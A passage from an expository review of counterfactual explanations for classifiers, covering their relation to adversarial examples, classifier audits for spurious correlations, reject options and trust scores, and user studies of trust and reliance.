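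For example, if $w = (3, 4)$ and the current score is $-5$, DeepFool changes the features by $(0.6, 0.8)$. The counterfactual method changes them by $(0.3, 0.4)$ when $\lambda = 25$ and by $(0.58, 0.77)$ when $\lambda = 1$. The difference between the two methods' changes is proportional to $m$, so they agree more closely for inputs near the boundary. For a neural network, the result holds only to the extent that the linear approximation is accurate.

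Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples can be equivalent even when they are generated with an autoencoder. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and an attack that produces "natural" adversarial examples both search for the smallest change to the latent code that changes the class. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two methods have the same objective if they share an encoder and decoder and no features are protected.

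They also compared how the methods ranked features by the size of the change, using census data and data on criminal defendants. Rank correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00 for a counterfactual method and an attack of the same type, and mostly between 0.63 and 0.86 for gradient methods and latent ones. C-CHVAE and the latent-space attack matched closely partly because they used the same decoder, but the match still means that the choice of autoencoder mattered more than whether the method was meant to explain or to deceive.

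### Counterfactuals that no training data support

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) uses the training data to separate useful counterfactuals from accidental ones. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. It is unjustified if it lies in an isolated region with no such example to support the classifier's decision.

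Such pockets can occur in accurate models. Laugel and colleagues trained a forest of three decision trees on two interlocking half-moons. The model was 98% accurate, but it classified one small square inside the blue region as red, even though the square contained no red examples.

To look for unjustified regions around an input, they sampled many points no farther away than the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They linked points of that class that lay close together, then checked whether each cluster connected to a training example, widening the area if necessary. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of inputs had unjustified regions nearby, with the highest figure for data on reoffending.

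They then ran three counterfactual methods on the inputs most at risk, where more than a quarter of the nearby points of the other class were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals were justified, with the lowest share on the small Iris dataset and at least 94% on the reoffending data. The methods often avoided the unjustified pockets, but a user could not tell when they had failed.

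These tests covered only data with few features, because densely sampling a neighbourhood is impractical for images. Justification is also different from faithfulness, since a counterfactual inside a pocket describes the classifier correctly even though the classifier has learned something wrong. Laugel and colleagues' early experiments suggested that adversarial examples usually satisfy the definition of justification, so it does not exclude attacks. They concluded that no existing method for explaining a trained model was faithful to both the model and the data.

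### Training the classifier to have plausible counterfactuals

If the classifier is at fault, one can change the classifier. In January 2026, the group behind ECCCo published *Counterfactual Training*, which searches for counterfactuals while the model is still learning and uses them to correct it. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick some training inputs and a random new class $y'$ for each, and search for counterfactuals.
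2. Pair each finished counterfactual $x'$ with a real example $x^+$ of the new class.
3. Keep an earlier point $\tilde{x}$ from the search, where the input has changed only slightly, as an adversarial example.
4. Update the weights to reduce

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda_1 \big[ E_\theta(x^+ \mid y') - E_\theta(x' \mid y') \big] + \lambda_2\, \ell(f(\tilde{x}), y) + \lambda_3 \big[ E_\theta(x^+ \mid y')^2 + E_\theta(x' \mid y')^2 \big].$$

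The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second raises the model's score for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual, so unrealistic inputs gradually lose their high scores and later searches have to end nearer to real data. The third trains the model to keep the original class after a slight change to the input, and the fourth prevents the energies from growing without limit.

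Users can also protect features that people cannot change, such as age. Training then ignores differences in those features between $x'$ and $x^+$, which tends to make the model rely on them less.

The group compared this with ordinary training of the same kind of network on nine datasets, using ECCCo for the searches. The first two columns below show how much implausibility fell, measured first by average distance to real examples and then by the difference between the two distributions. The third shows how much the required changes shrank when some features were protected. A dash means no statistically significant effect, and a negative number means the result got worse.

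| Dataset | Fall in distance to real examples | Fall in difference between distributions | Fall in size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 26% | 51% | 16% |
| Circles | 59% | 94% | 43% |
| Half-moons | 20% | – | 5% |
| Overlapping clusters | – | – | 41% |
| Adult (census) | – | 34% | – |
| Californian housing | 11% | 63% | 44% |
| Credit-card default | 10% | 50% | −18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 66% |
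| MNIST | 6% | – | −35% |

The largest gains in plausibility were on artificial data. Overlapping clusters showed no gain on either plausibility measure, and the census data improved only on the second. The group suggests that the many categorical features in the census data made it hard to find enough valid counterfactuals during training. For MNIST and credit-card default, the required changes grew, probably because small, adversarial changes had been enough to reach the new class after ordinary training.

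These scores cover only valid counterfactuals, and validity sometimes fell. Without protected features, it dropped from 99% to 68% on the census data and from 100% to 72% on credit-card default. Longer searches can recover some of the loss. The models also became much more resistant to adversarial attacks, with little loss of ordinary accuracy except on Give Me Some Credit. On that dataset, protecting age made the model rely on it more, by one measure.

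The method requires extra computation and control over training, though using it for only the second half of training also helped. It cannot explain a model already in use without altering that model. Among the search methods, ECCCo generally gave the largest gains, while REVISE gave smaller, more variable ones and was more likely to make plausibility worse. Counterfactuals that depend heavily on an autoencoder expose fewer of the classifier's own faults, so training has less to correct.

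## Finding where a classifier fails

A single counterfactual can expose a fault in how a classifier treats one input, but a developer also needs to know how common the fault is. If the hospital label fades in the healthy version of one pneumonia scan, the change may be an artifact of the search, but if it fades in the healthy versions of 70 out of 80 scans, the classifier may well depend on the label.

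Test accuracy often hides a classifier's reliance on misleading patterns. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test images often contain the same misleading patterns as the training images. For example, one classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. It would score well on any test set whose horse pictures had the tag, but could fail on a horse picture without it.

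### An audit procedure

An audit repeats the counterfactual search on many inputs and looks for patterns in the results:

1. Sample inputs that the classifier did not train on, with enough from each class and each group that matters, such as men and women or the patients of each hospital.
2. Generate a counterfactual for each input, and count the failed searches in each group.
3. Test some of the counterfactuals for faithfulness. If much of the change comes from the autoencoder, fix that before going on.
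4. For each counterfactual, record its distance from the original, its new class, and which features changed in which direction.
5. Summarise these records by class and group, and look for changes that should not matter for the task.
6. Change only the suspicious feature in real inputs, and see how often the predicted class changes.

The last step is necessary because several features usually change together. Suppose that, among the healthy versions of 80 pneumonia scans, 75 have clearer lungs and 70 have a fainter label. The developer erases the label from the original scans without touching the lungs, and the classifier classifies 66 as healthy. Clearing the lungs and keeping the label changes the classification of only 5. The classifier therefore relies mainly on the label, which the counterfactuals alone could not show. Kelly and colleagues' patch edits suit this kind of test.

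The recorded distance is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, since the search may have missed a closer crossing. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* uses a quick estimate that needs no search. If $g(x)$ is the gap between the classifier's two highest scores, the distance is roughly

$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

If the gap is 2 and closes at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, the boundary is about 0.4 units away. This estimate assumes the rate stays constant, so it is least reliable for inputs far from the boundary.

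Recording the classifier's label at each step of the search can also expose errors that the final counterfactual doesn't show. When Joshi and colleagues turned a handwritten 5 into a 7, a simple classifier labelled the intermediate images 8, although they already looked like 7s to a person.

An audit applies only to the version of the classifier the developer tested. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* calls counterfactuals brittle as audit tools because retraining the last layer alone can change them. A developer should therefore repeat the audit after any retraining, even if accuracy stays the same.

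### Hair colour and gender

Joshi and colleagues carried out a small audit of this kind with xGEMs, their latent search method. They trained two networks to tell black hair from blond in photographs of celebrities. They trained the first on all available faces with either hair colour, and the second on a deliberately biased selection in which everyone with black hair was a man and everyone with blond hair was a woman.

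Joshi and colleagues then generated counterfactuals with the other hair colour and ran a separate gender classifier on them. Changing someone's hair colour should not change their gender, so the share of counterfactuals with a different gender measures how far the two are entangled. The gender classifier was about 99% accurate, and they had adjusted it to make the same kinds of error equally often for both hair colours.

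| Original face | Gender changed, ordinary training data | Gender changed, biased training data |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All faces | 17.0% | 43.2% |

The increases occur where the bias would produce them. If a network has learned to associate blond hair with women, a counterfactual can change its prediction for a black-haired man to "blond" by making him look female. This doesn't work for a black-haired woman, who already looks female. Blond women show the largest increase, about tenfold. The biased network's counterfactuals also tended to change the background more than the hair.

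In the first column, nearly half of the black-haired men changed gender even with ordinary training data. The generator may be partly responsible. The group figures imply that men made up only about 6% of the blond faces, so the generator had probably seen too few blond men to draw them well. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the generator. Because both networks used the same generator, the difference between the columns is better evidence of bias than either column alone.

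On a shared validation set, the ordinary network was 99.3% accurate and the biased one 91.6%. A developer would know from that drop that something was wrong, but not what. If the validation set had the same bias as the training data, there might have been no drop.

Joshi and colleagues also compared distances across groups. For about 4,000 faces, they plotted the classifier's confidence against how far the image had moved, and fitted an S-shaped curve whose midpoint marks where confidence falls to one half. For both networks they tested this way, the midpoint came at a shorter distance for blond men, which suggests the networks were less sure about this group.

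### A set of counterfactuals instead of one

Most methods combine their aims into one loss, so the weight given to each aim determines which counterfactual a user sees. In *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022) score plausibility, the size of the change and the effect on the classifier's output separately, and return a set of counterfactuals.

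A GAN produces the images. For faces, its generator has an encoder and a decoder, and takes a list of attributes such as hair colour and glasses. The search starts with 100 random changes to this list, then combines and mutates them over 50 generations, testing about 5,000 in all. The GAN's discriminator, which learned to tell real images from generated ones, supplies the plausibility score.

The search keeps a candidate unless another one is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. Consider these three:

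| Candidate | Plausibility (higher is better) | Size of change (lower is better) | Effect on output (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

B scores better than C on every measure, so C is discarded. A and B are both kept because A is more plausible and closer to the original, while B changes the classifier's output more. A result like A may not change the output enough to change the predicted class, in which case it is not strictly a counterfactual.

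Del Ser and colleagues audited six classifiers, starting from one randomly chosen test example for each.

| Task | Accuracy | What the search changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe or other footwear | 94% | Colour, while the shape stayed the same | Training images of shoes had similar shapes and orientations, and were darker than the background |
| Man or woman | 98% | Blonde hair, a smile and glasses | Combinations of these attributes were mostly found on women |
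| 1,000 kinds of object (crab to pyjamas) | 75% | Colour, while traces of the crab's legs remained | The classes are so different that no result was both plausible and highly effective |
| Chair or Xbox, in 3D | 96% | A denser middle part | Rescaling had removed the difference in size |
| Cathedral or office | 98% | A whitened background | No cathedral in the training data had a fully overcast sky |
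| Handwritten digits (a 4) | 96% | Missing pieces of the digit | The training data contained mostly complete digits |

The face result shows why it helps to look at a counterfactual's attributes together. In the training data, glasses alone were more common on men, but glasses with blonde hair and a smile were more common on women. A developer who checked one attribute at a time would have missed this pattern. Del Ser and colleagues found it by noticing the combination in the counterfactuals and then counting how often it occurred in the data.

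After a class of partly erased digits was added to the training data, the search produced results that no longer looked like digits, so erasing part of a digit was no longer an easy way to fool the classifier while keeping the image recognisable.

These findings come from one example per task, so they identify possible biases but don't show how often each one affects a prediction. The explanations for the shoes and the faces are the most convincing, because Del Ser and colleagues checked them against average brightness and attribute counts in the training data. Most of the classifiers were also small, and the footwear classifier had only 300 images for training and validation combined.

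Once an audit has found a bias, counterfactuals can also help remove it. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on image classifiers whose training data contained few exceptions to a misleading pattern. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds counterfactuals to the training data, was the most consistently effective. It was also the only method that did not need labels showing which images contained the misleading feature. Bender and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, so an independent comparison would be useful.

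### Refusing predictions near the boundary

A short distance between an input and its counterfactual can also indicate that a single prediction may be unreliable. If a tiny change to an input would give it another class, a small measurement error could have done the same. A system can pass such inputs to a person instead of classifying them.

Suppose ten inputs lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 from their nearest counterfactuals, and the classifier mislabels the ones at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

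| Refuse predictions closer than | Predictions kept | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| 0.45 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

A limit of 0.25 removes two errors and no correct predictions, but the error at 0.7 remains. Raising the limit to 0.45 lowers accuracy because it removes only correct predictions. Removing the last error requires a limit above 0.7, which also removes four correct predictions.

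Errors like the one at 0.7 are typical of a classifier that relies on a shortcut. Such a classifier could place a scan of healthy lungs with a bold hospital label deep inside the pneumonia region. Refusal rules therefore catch ambiguous inputs better than they catch the systematic faults the audit is meant to find.

For prototype classifiers, the distance to the boundary comes from a formula. Let $d^+$ be the squared distance from the input to its nearest prototype $p^+$, and $d^-$ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class, $p^-$. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* compares two scores of this kind:

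$$r_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{|d^+ - d^-|}{2\,\|p^+ - p^-\|^2}, \qquad r_{\text{relative}} = \frac{d^- - d^+}{d^- + d^+}.$$

The system refuses the input if the score is below a threshold. For the earlier prototypes at $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$, $d^+ = 2$ and $d^- = 10$. The boundary score is 0.25, meaning that the input's distance from the boundary is a quarter of the distance between the prototypes. The relative score is 0.67. For the input $(1, 100)$, which is far from both prototypes, the boundary score is still 0.25, but the relative score falls to 0.0004. The system can therefore also use the relative score to reject inputs unlike anything in the training data.

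One can choose the threshold by plotting accuracy against the share of refused inputs on labelled data. The 2022 experiments used the threshold at which this curve bends most sharply. The best threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with a refusal.

A counterfactual can explain the refusal too, by giving the smallest change that would lift the score above the threshold. The paper tested such explanations by adding noise to 30% of the features in four datasets, three of them medical, and checking whether explanations of the resulting refusals included the noisy features. Explanations based on the relative score included 96% to 100% of the noisy features. Those based on the boundary score included only 45% to 72%, probably because they changed so few features, about 4 out of 30 on the breast cancer data. A doctor who rechecked only the measurements in a short explanation could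 miss other faulty ones.

### Comparing the prediction with nearby data

The trust score, which Alibi uses to filter counterfactuals, started as a way to judge a classifier's predictions. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first discard the training examples in the sparsest areas of each class, which may be outliers. The score is then

$$\frac{\text{distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class}}.$$

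Suppose a lender's model accepts an applicant who is 4 units from the nearest accepted applicant and 2 units from the nearest refused one. Her score is 2/4, or 0.5. A score below 1 means the nearest example is from a class other than the predicted one, so the prediction should be checked.

The trust score does not use the classifier's boundary, so it can catch some errors that a distance rule misses. The error at 0.7 in the example could still get a low score if the surrounding data belonged to another class.

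On five small standard datasets, with three kinds of classifier, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image datasets, the score improved on confidence little or not at all, and Jiang and colleagues call the result for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, essentially negative. In their theory, a low score means only that, under certain assumptions, the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. The score does not predict the mistakes that even the best possible classifier makes where classes overlap.

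Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*, consider the nearest-neighbour search infeasible for large modern networks. Their score, GradTrust, uses the changes that a network's last layer would need if the correct label were a different class. They tested how well each score separated correct predictions from errors, using 14 networks and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. GradTrust did better than the networks' ordinary confidence on all 14. The margin between the top two classes did better than ordinary confidence on 13, and better than GradTrust on five of the newer networks. The margin is worth trying first because it takes a single subtraction.

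*Know When to Abstain* (2025) also uses distances, but its scores measure whether an input is closer to the training examples that the classifier got right or to those it got wrong.

### Predicting errors and showing how to fix them

Another option is to train a second network to predict when the classifier is wrong. *Probing Network Decisions* (Joung, Lee and Choi, 2025) calls this network a prober. It takes the classifier's activations just before the last layer as input and predicts whether the classification is correct (a "hit") or wrong (a "miss"). It requires labelled examples only during training.

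In the table, the ranking score is the chance that the prober rates a random correct prediction as more likely to be correct than a random error. The last column gives the share of errors the prober accepts when it is set to accept 95% of correct predictions.

| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Ranking score | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 3.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 92.9% | 86.4% | 45.5% |
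| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 79.6% | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| ImageNette (photographs) | 83.9% | 84.2% | 59.5% |

The prober works well on digits and much less well elsewhere. Its plain accuracy is misleading because the classifier's errors are rare. On Fashion-MNIST, the prober was right 92.3% of the time, but always predicting a hit would have been right 92.9% of the time.

When the prober predicts a miss, Joung and colleagues search for a version of the image that it would predict to be a hit. As in xGEMs, the search follows a gradient through latent space, but it raises the prober's score for a hit instead of aiming for a target class. The codes come from a normalizing flow, so the original image can be encoded and decoded without loss. If the classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9, for example, the search might open the loop at the top, and the altered strokes would show what caused the error.

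The only test was on MNIST. The classifier correctly labeled about 25% of the images that the prober had flagged and about 90% of their altered versions. With the altered versions, it corrected 86.7% of its errors and kept all its correct answers. These percentages could come from a sample as small as 20 images, with 13 of 15 errors corrected.

The method is also likely to miss confident errors. On all four datasets, the classifier's confidence was lower on the images the prober flagged, and Joung and colleagues conclude that the prober detects uncertainty. The search can also lead to a clear example of the wrong class, because it looks for an image that the classifier labels confidently and has no access to the true label. This may explain the 13% of errors that remained.

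### Failures that counterfactuals do not reveal

An audit based on counterfactuals cannot measure a classifier's accuracy, because each counterfactual compares two of the classifier's own predictions and accuracy depends on the true classes. The ease of finding counterfactuals does not indicate accuracy either. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* compared two MNIST digit classifiers whose accuracy differed by one percentage point. With the same search limits, the share of inputs whose predicted class the search could change differed by 65 points.

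The autoencoder's training data limit what an audit can find. If an autoencoder has learned only from adults' chest scans, its counterfactuals will look like adults' scans, and the audit won't show how the classifier performs on children's scans. The same applies to a new scanner or a disease that appeared after training. To find those failures, auditors need new, labelled examples from the people and equipment concerned.

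Counterfactuals also do not identify causes in the world. Suppose doctors give a drug only to patients strong enough to tolerate it. A model trained on hospital records may learn that patients on the drug are less likely to die, and the counterfactual for a high-risk patient may add the drug. The counterfactual correctly describes the model, but the drug could be useless or harmful. Finding out whether it helps would take a clinical trial or an analysis that accounts for how doctors choose who receives it.

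## Helping users decide when to trust a prediction

An audit tells a developer how a classifier behaves over many inputs, but a doctor with a single scan has to decide whether to accept the prediction for one patient. A counterfactual is meant to help her by showing a version of the scan that the classifier would call healthy. If the lungs are clear in that version, she has some reason to accept a diagnosis of pneumonia. If only the hospital's label has faded, she should ignore the diagnosis and read the scan herself.

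Few researchers have checked whether people use counterfactuals this way. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Delaney and colleagues that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method test it on users. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) cites a review that found user tests in about one in three studies, often with weak statistics. The two counts probably cover different sets of papers, but both are low for a technique meant to inform people.

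### Trust, reliance and appropriate trust

Trust is a feeling, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the system". Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a model's answer instead of one's own. Appropriate trust means relying on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong, so a study that measures it has to include wrong predictions and count people's responses to them separately.

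Suppose a classifier makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, 80 of them right. A doctor either follows each diagnosis or overrides it, and overriding a wrong one gives the right answer. The table compares her decisions without an explanation and with each of two hypothetical explanations.

| | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 | 70 |
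| Explanation A | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 74 |
| Explanation B | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 | 88 |

Explanation A increases her reliance on the classifier the most. It even improves her decisions a little, because the classifier is usually right and she now overrides it less. But she follows 90% of both its right and its wrong diagnoses, so she no longer distinguishes between them. Only explanation B produces appropriate trust, but a study that measured only how many diagnoses she followed would rank it below A.

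Many studies test whether people can tell which features a model uses or what it will predict, rather than whether they trust it appropriately. This understanding should help people decide when to trust a model, but it may not be enough. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

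### Radiologists and false positives

Cohen and colleagues tested their Latent Shift videos, in which the signs of a disease gradually disappear, on two radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience. The radiologists saw 240 chest X-rays that a classifier had flagged for one of six findings, such as an enlarged heart. Half of the flags were false positives. Each radiologist rated their confidence in every prediction twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once with three standard heat maps of important pixels and once with the counterfactual video and a heat map made from it.

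With the video, confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues had expected wrong predictions to get lower ratings, and they say the result raises concerns about overconfidence. They add that some of the labels used to identify wrong predictions may have been incorrect.

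The study is too small to show whether the videos inflate confidence in wrong predictions. If we treat the 240 ratings of wrong predictions as independent, the published spread gives a 95% range of roughly −0.09 to 0.17 for the change in confidence. That range includes both no change and a rise as large as the one for correct predictions. The two rises differ by only 0.11 points, which by the same rough calculation could be due to chance.

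The radiologists reported how much trust they felt, separately for right and wrong predictions. This brings the study closer than most to measuring appropriate trust, but the radiologists never had to accept or reject a diagnosis. The study also had no condition without an explanation, and at least one of the two radiologists seems to have been a co-author, judging by the initials.

A later summary of the same experiment, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), gives results for individual findings. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 points for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, it rose by 0.23 for correct predictions and fell by 0.03 for wrong ones. The summary suggests that the result on masses arose because the classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small implanted device, for a mass, and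 the video revealed the mistake by shrinking the port. Counterfactuals ought to work this way, but masses and atelectasis had the best results of the six findings, and each average comes from only 40 ratings.

The radiologists' comments also gave details that a developer could not have learned from a rating from 1 to 5. Both thought that the classifier handled pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung, badly. One was sure that it sometimes predicted the condition just because the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it.

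### Lay people and pneumonia

We can learn little from two radiologists about how patients, who also have to make sense of diagnoses, would use these explanations. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) studied 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Its method trains a pair of GANs to turn X-rays with pneumonia into healthy ones and the reverse, with an extra loss term that rewards a change in the classifier's decision. Adding that term raised the share of generated images that changed class from 38% to 95%.

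Each participant saw 12 X-rays, half of them misclassified, and predicted what the classifier had decided. One group could move a slider that turned the X-ray into its counterfactual. For the other two groups, the slider added a heat map from either LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LIME marks the regions that matter most in a simple approximation of the model, while LRP traces the decision back through the network to the pixels.

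The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's decisions much better than either of the other groups, by about one and a half standard deviations, but the task favoured them. A counterfactual nearly always belongs to the other class, so someone who moves the slider and sees cloudy lungs become clear can infer that the classifier had labelled the original image pneumonia. A heat map of important regions doesn't provide this clue. The result therefore shows that people could interpret the counterfactuals, but not that they had learned how the classifier would treat a new X-ray.

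Participants' own descriptions of the classifier are better evidence of understanding. When Mertes and colleagues asked them afterwards what the classifier based its decisions on, the counterfactual group more often gave the correct answer, the cloudiness of the lungs. People who had seen heat maps tended to name places, such as the abdomen or the armpits. Mertes and colleagues expect this advantage mainly where a decision depends on texture, because a heat map can show where the texture is but not what it looks like.

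The counterfactual group reported more trust than the LRP group, but not significantly more than the LIME group, when rating two statements about the system as a whole. The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did but predicted its decisions far less accurately, so Mertes and colleagues suspect that the LIME group's trust was unjustified. They did not measure reliance. They also did not include a group without explanations, so the study cannot show whether counterfactuals raised trust or LRP lowered it.

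### Counterfactuals against a grid of images

Sixt and colleagues used a tougher comparison. They tested counterfactuals against both another explanation method and a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the model's scores, which anyone with access to the model can make.

The study used images of two invented block animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The training images were biased so that the colour and shape of the blocks also partly predicted the class, while background and posture did not. Of 240 participants recruited online, all with academic degrees, 192 gave usable answers. Each saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the model. A third group saw "concepts", image regions that the network's internal features respond to. The table shows the share of correct answers.

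| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Image grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals did about as well as the grid (p = 0.44), but they were better at revealing the colour bias, which grid users often missed. Some grid users reasoned that colour could not matter because blue animals appeared in both classes. Most people who expected every image to fit a rule in this way missed the bias. A counterfactual avoids this problem by showing the same animal changing colour as its score changes.

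Counterfactuals did worse on the background, which changed slightly in each series of images, by 0.045 on a scale where leg position changed by 0.662. Most participants missed this change or dismissed it, but 12 of the 62 people in the group concluded from it that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues generated these counterfactuals with an invertible network, which reproduces its input exactly. Autoencoders usually introduce errors when they reproduce an input, so their counterfactuals could easily mislead more people this way.

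This study measured understanding but none of the three forms of trust. Sixt and colleagues also did not include the comparisons of single attributes in their preregistered plan, although they corrected for the number of tests.

### Predicting what the model will do

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its behaviour on inputs they have not seen explained. Hase and Bansal (2020) based their experiment in *Evaluating Explainable AI* on this idea. They avoided a loophole in the pneumonia study by never explaining the input whose class people had to predict. They also used equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions, so guessing the true class would not help.

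They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 responses. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Two of the explanations are close relatives of the methods described earlier:

- The prototype explanation showed the training example that was nearest to the input in a network's latent space, along with the features that made the two similar.
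- The boundary explanation changed the input one word or feature at a time until the model's prediction flipped, and showed the model's score at each step. Hase and Bansal adapted the idea from latent searches such as xGEMs.

The participants took two kinds of test. In one, they studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the output for an altered version. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell once they had explanations.

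| Explanation | New inputs (69.7% before) | Altered inputs (63.1% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the prototype's gain on altered inputs was statistically significant (p = 0.032), and with ten comparisons in the table, one such result could be due to chance. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, about 1 to 18 points for the prototype and −9 to 14 for the boundary explanation, so the experiment does not establish that prototypes are better. The two groups were also not predicting quite the same thing, because the prototype explanation came with its own model, which was slightly less accurate than the one the boundary explanation described.

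The boundary explanation's poor result is still a reason for caution about counterfactuals. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the explanation changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "sappy", to make the prediction negative. Participants then had to predict the model's output for a version with other substitutions, such as "teary". Seeing one set of changes that crossed the boundary told them little about whether a different set would.

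Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better with explanations they rated more highly, though their data could not rule out a modest link. This study also tested understanding and did not test whether people would follow the model.

### Single values and ranges

To measure reliance, Röber and colleagues asked 236 people recruited online to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a model. The paper's abstract describes a within-subjects design, but each person saw at most one type of explanation, so the comparisons are between groups. One group got no explanation, and another got scores for the importance of each feature. A third got a single counterfactual, which gave the changes that would lower the predicted price by 50,000. The fourth got a range of values for each feature instead of a single value,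 for example a living area of 90 to 100 square metres instead of 95.

Everyone completed three blocks of trials:

1. In 20 trials, they saw a house, the model's price and the explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. In another 20, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and the model's price. The explanation came afterwards, as feedback.
3. In the last 30, they chose whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

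In the first block, people who saw ranges made errors 0.164 smaller on a standardised scale than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.05). Single counterfactuals reduced errors by 0.123 (p = 0.079) and importance scores by 0.097 (p = 0.163), but neither reduction was significant. In the second block, none of the explanations helped people predict either the model's price or the true one. In the third, only the group that had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than the control group. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, this difference disappeared, and every group chose the model most of the time.

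The explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, so the data do not support the abstract's claim that ranges were clearly superior. Results just above and just below the threshold for significance can be nearly the same size, as 0.164 and 0.123 are here.

Röber and colleagues treat the smaller errors in the first block as a sign of understanding. People who saw ranges may instead have moved their estimates closer to the model's price, which was on the screen. That would also fit the second block, where the model's price was not shown and the advantage disappeared.

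Relying more on the model probably helped these participants, who tended to make larger errors when they decided for themselves. But the study measured overall reliance, which is like counting the total diagnoses followed in the earlier doctor example. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't say whether the extra trust was warranted.

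### Closest or plausible

Much of the work on autoencoders and prototypes assumes that a realistic counterfactual is more useful than a merely close one. Kuhl and colleagues tested this assumption with a game in which 100 people recruited online had to keep a pack of aliens well fed. Players chose how much of each of five plants to feed the pack, which grew or shrank as a result. After every two rounds, they saw which choice would have given a better result.

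For half of the players, this advice was the closest counterfactual. For the others, Kuhl and colleagues picked only from the model's training examples to ensure that the counterfactual was plausible. Players had to discover that plant 2 made the pack grow only if they also chose one or two of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5.

Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from the plausible ones. Kuhl and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because they expected plausible counterfactuals to gradually show players what typical data looked like. In a survey afterwards, the two groups did not differ in how useful or understandable they found the advice, so the players with plausible counterfactuals apparently did not notice that theirs was less helpful.

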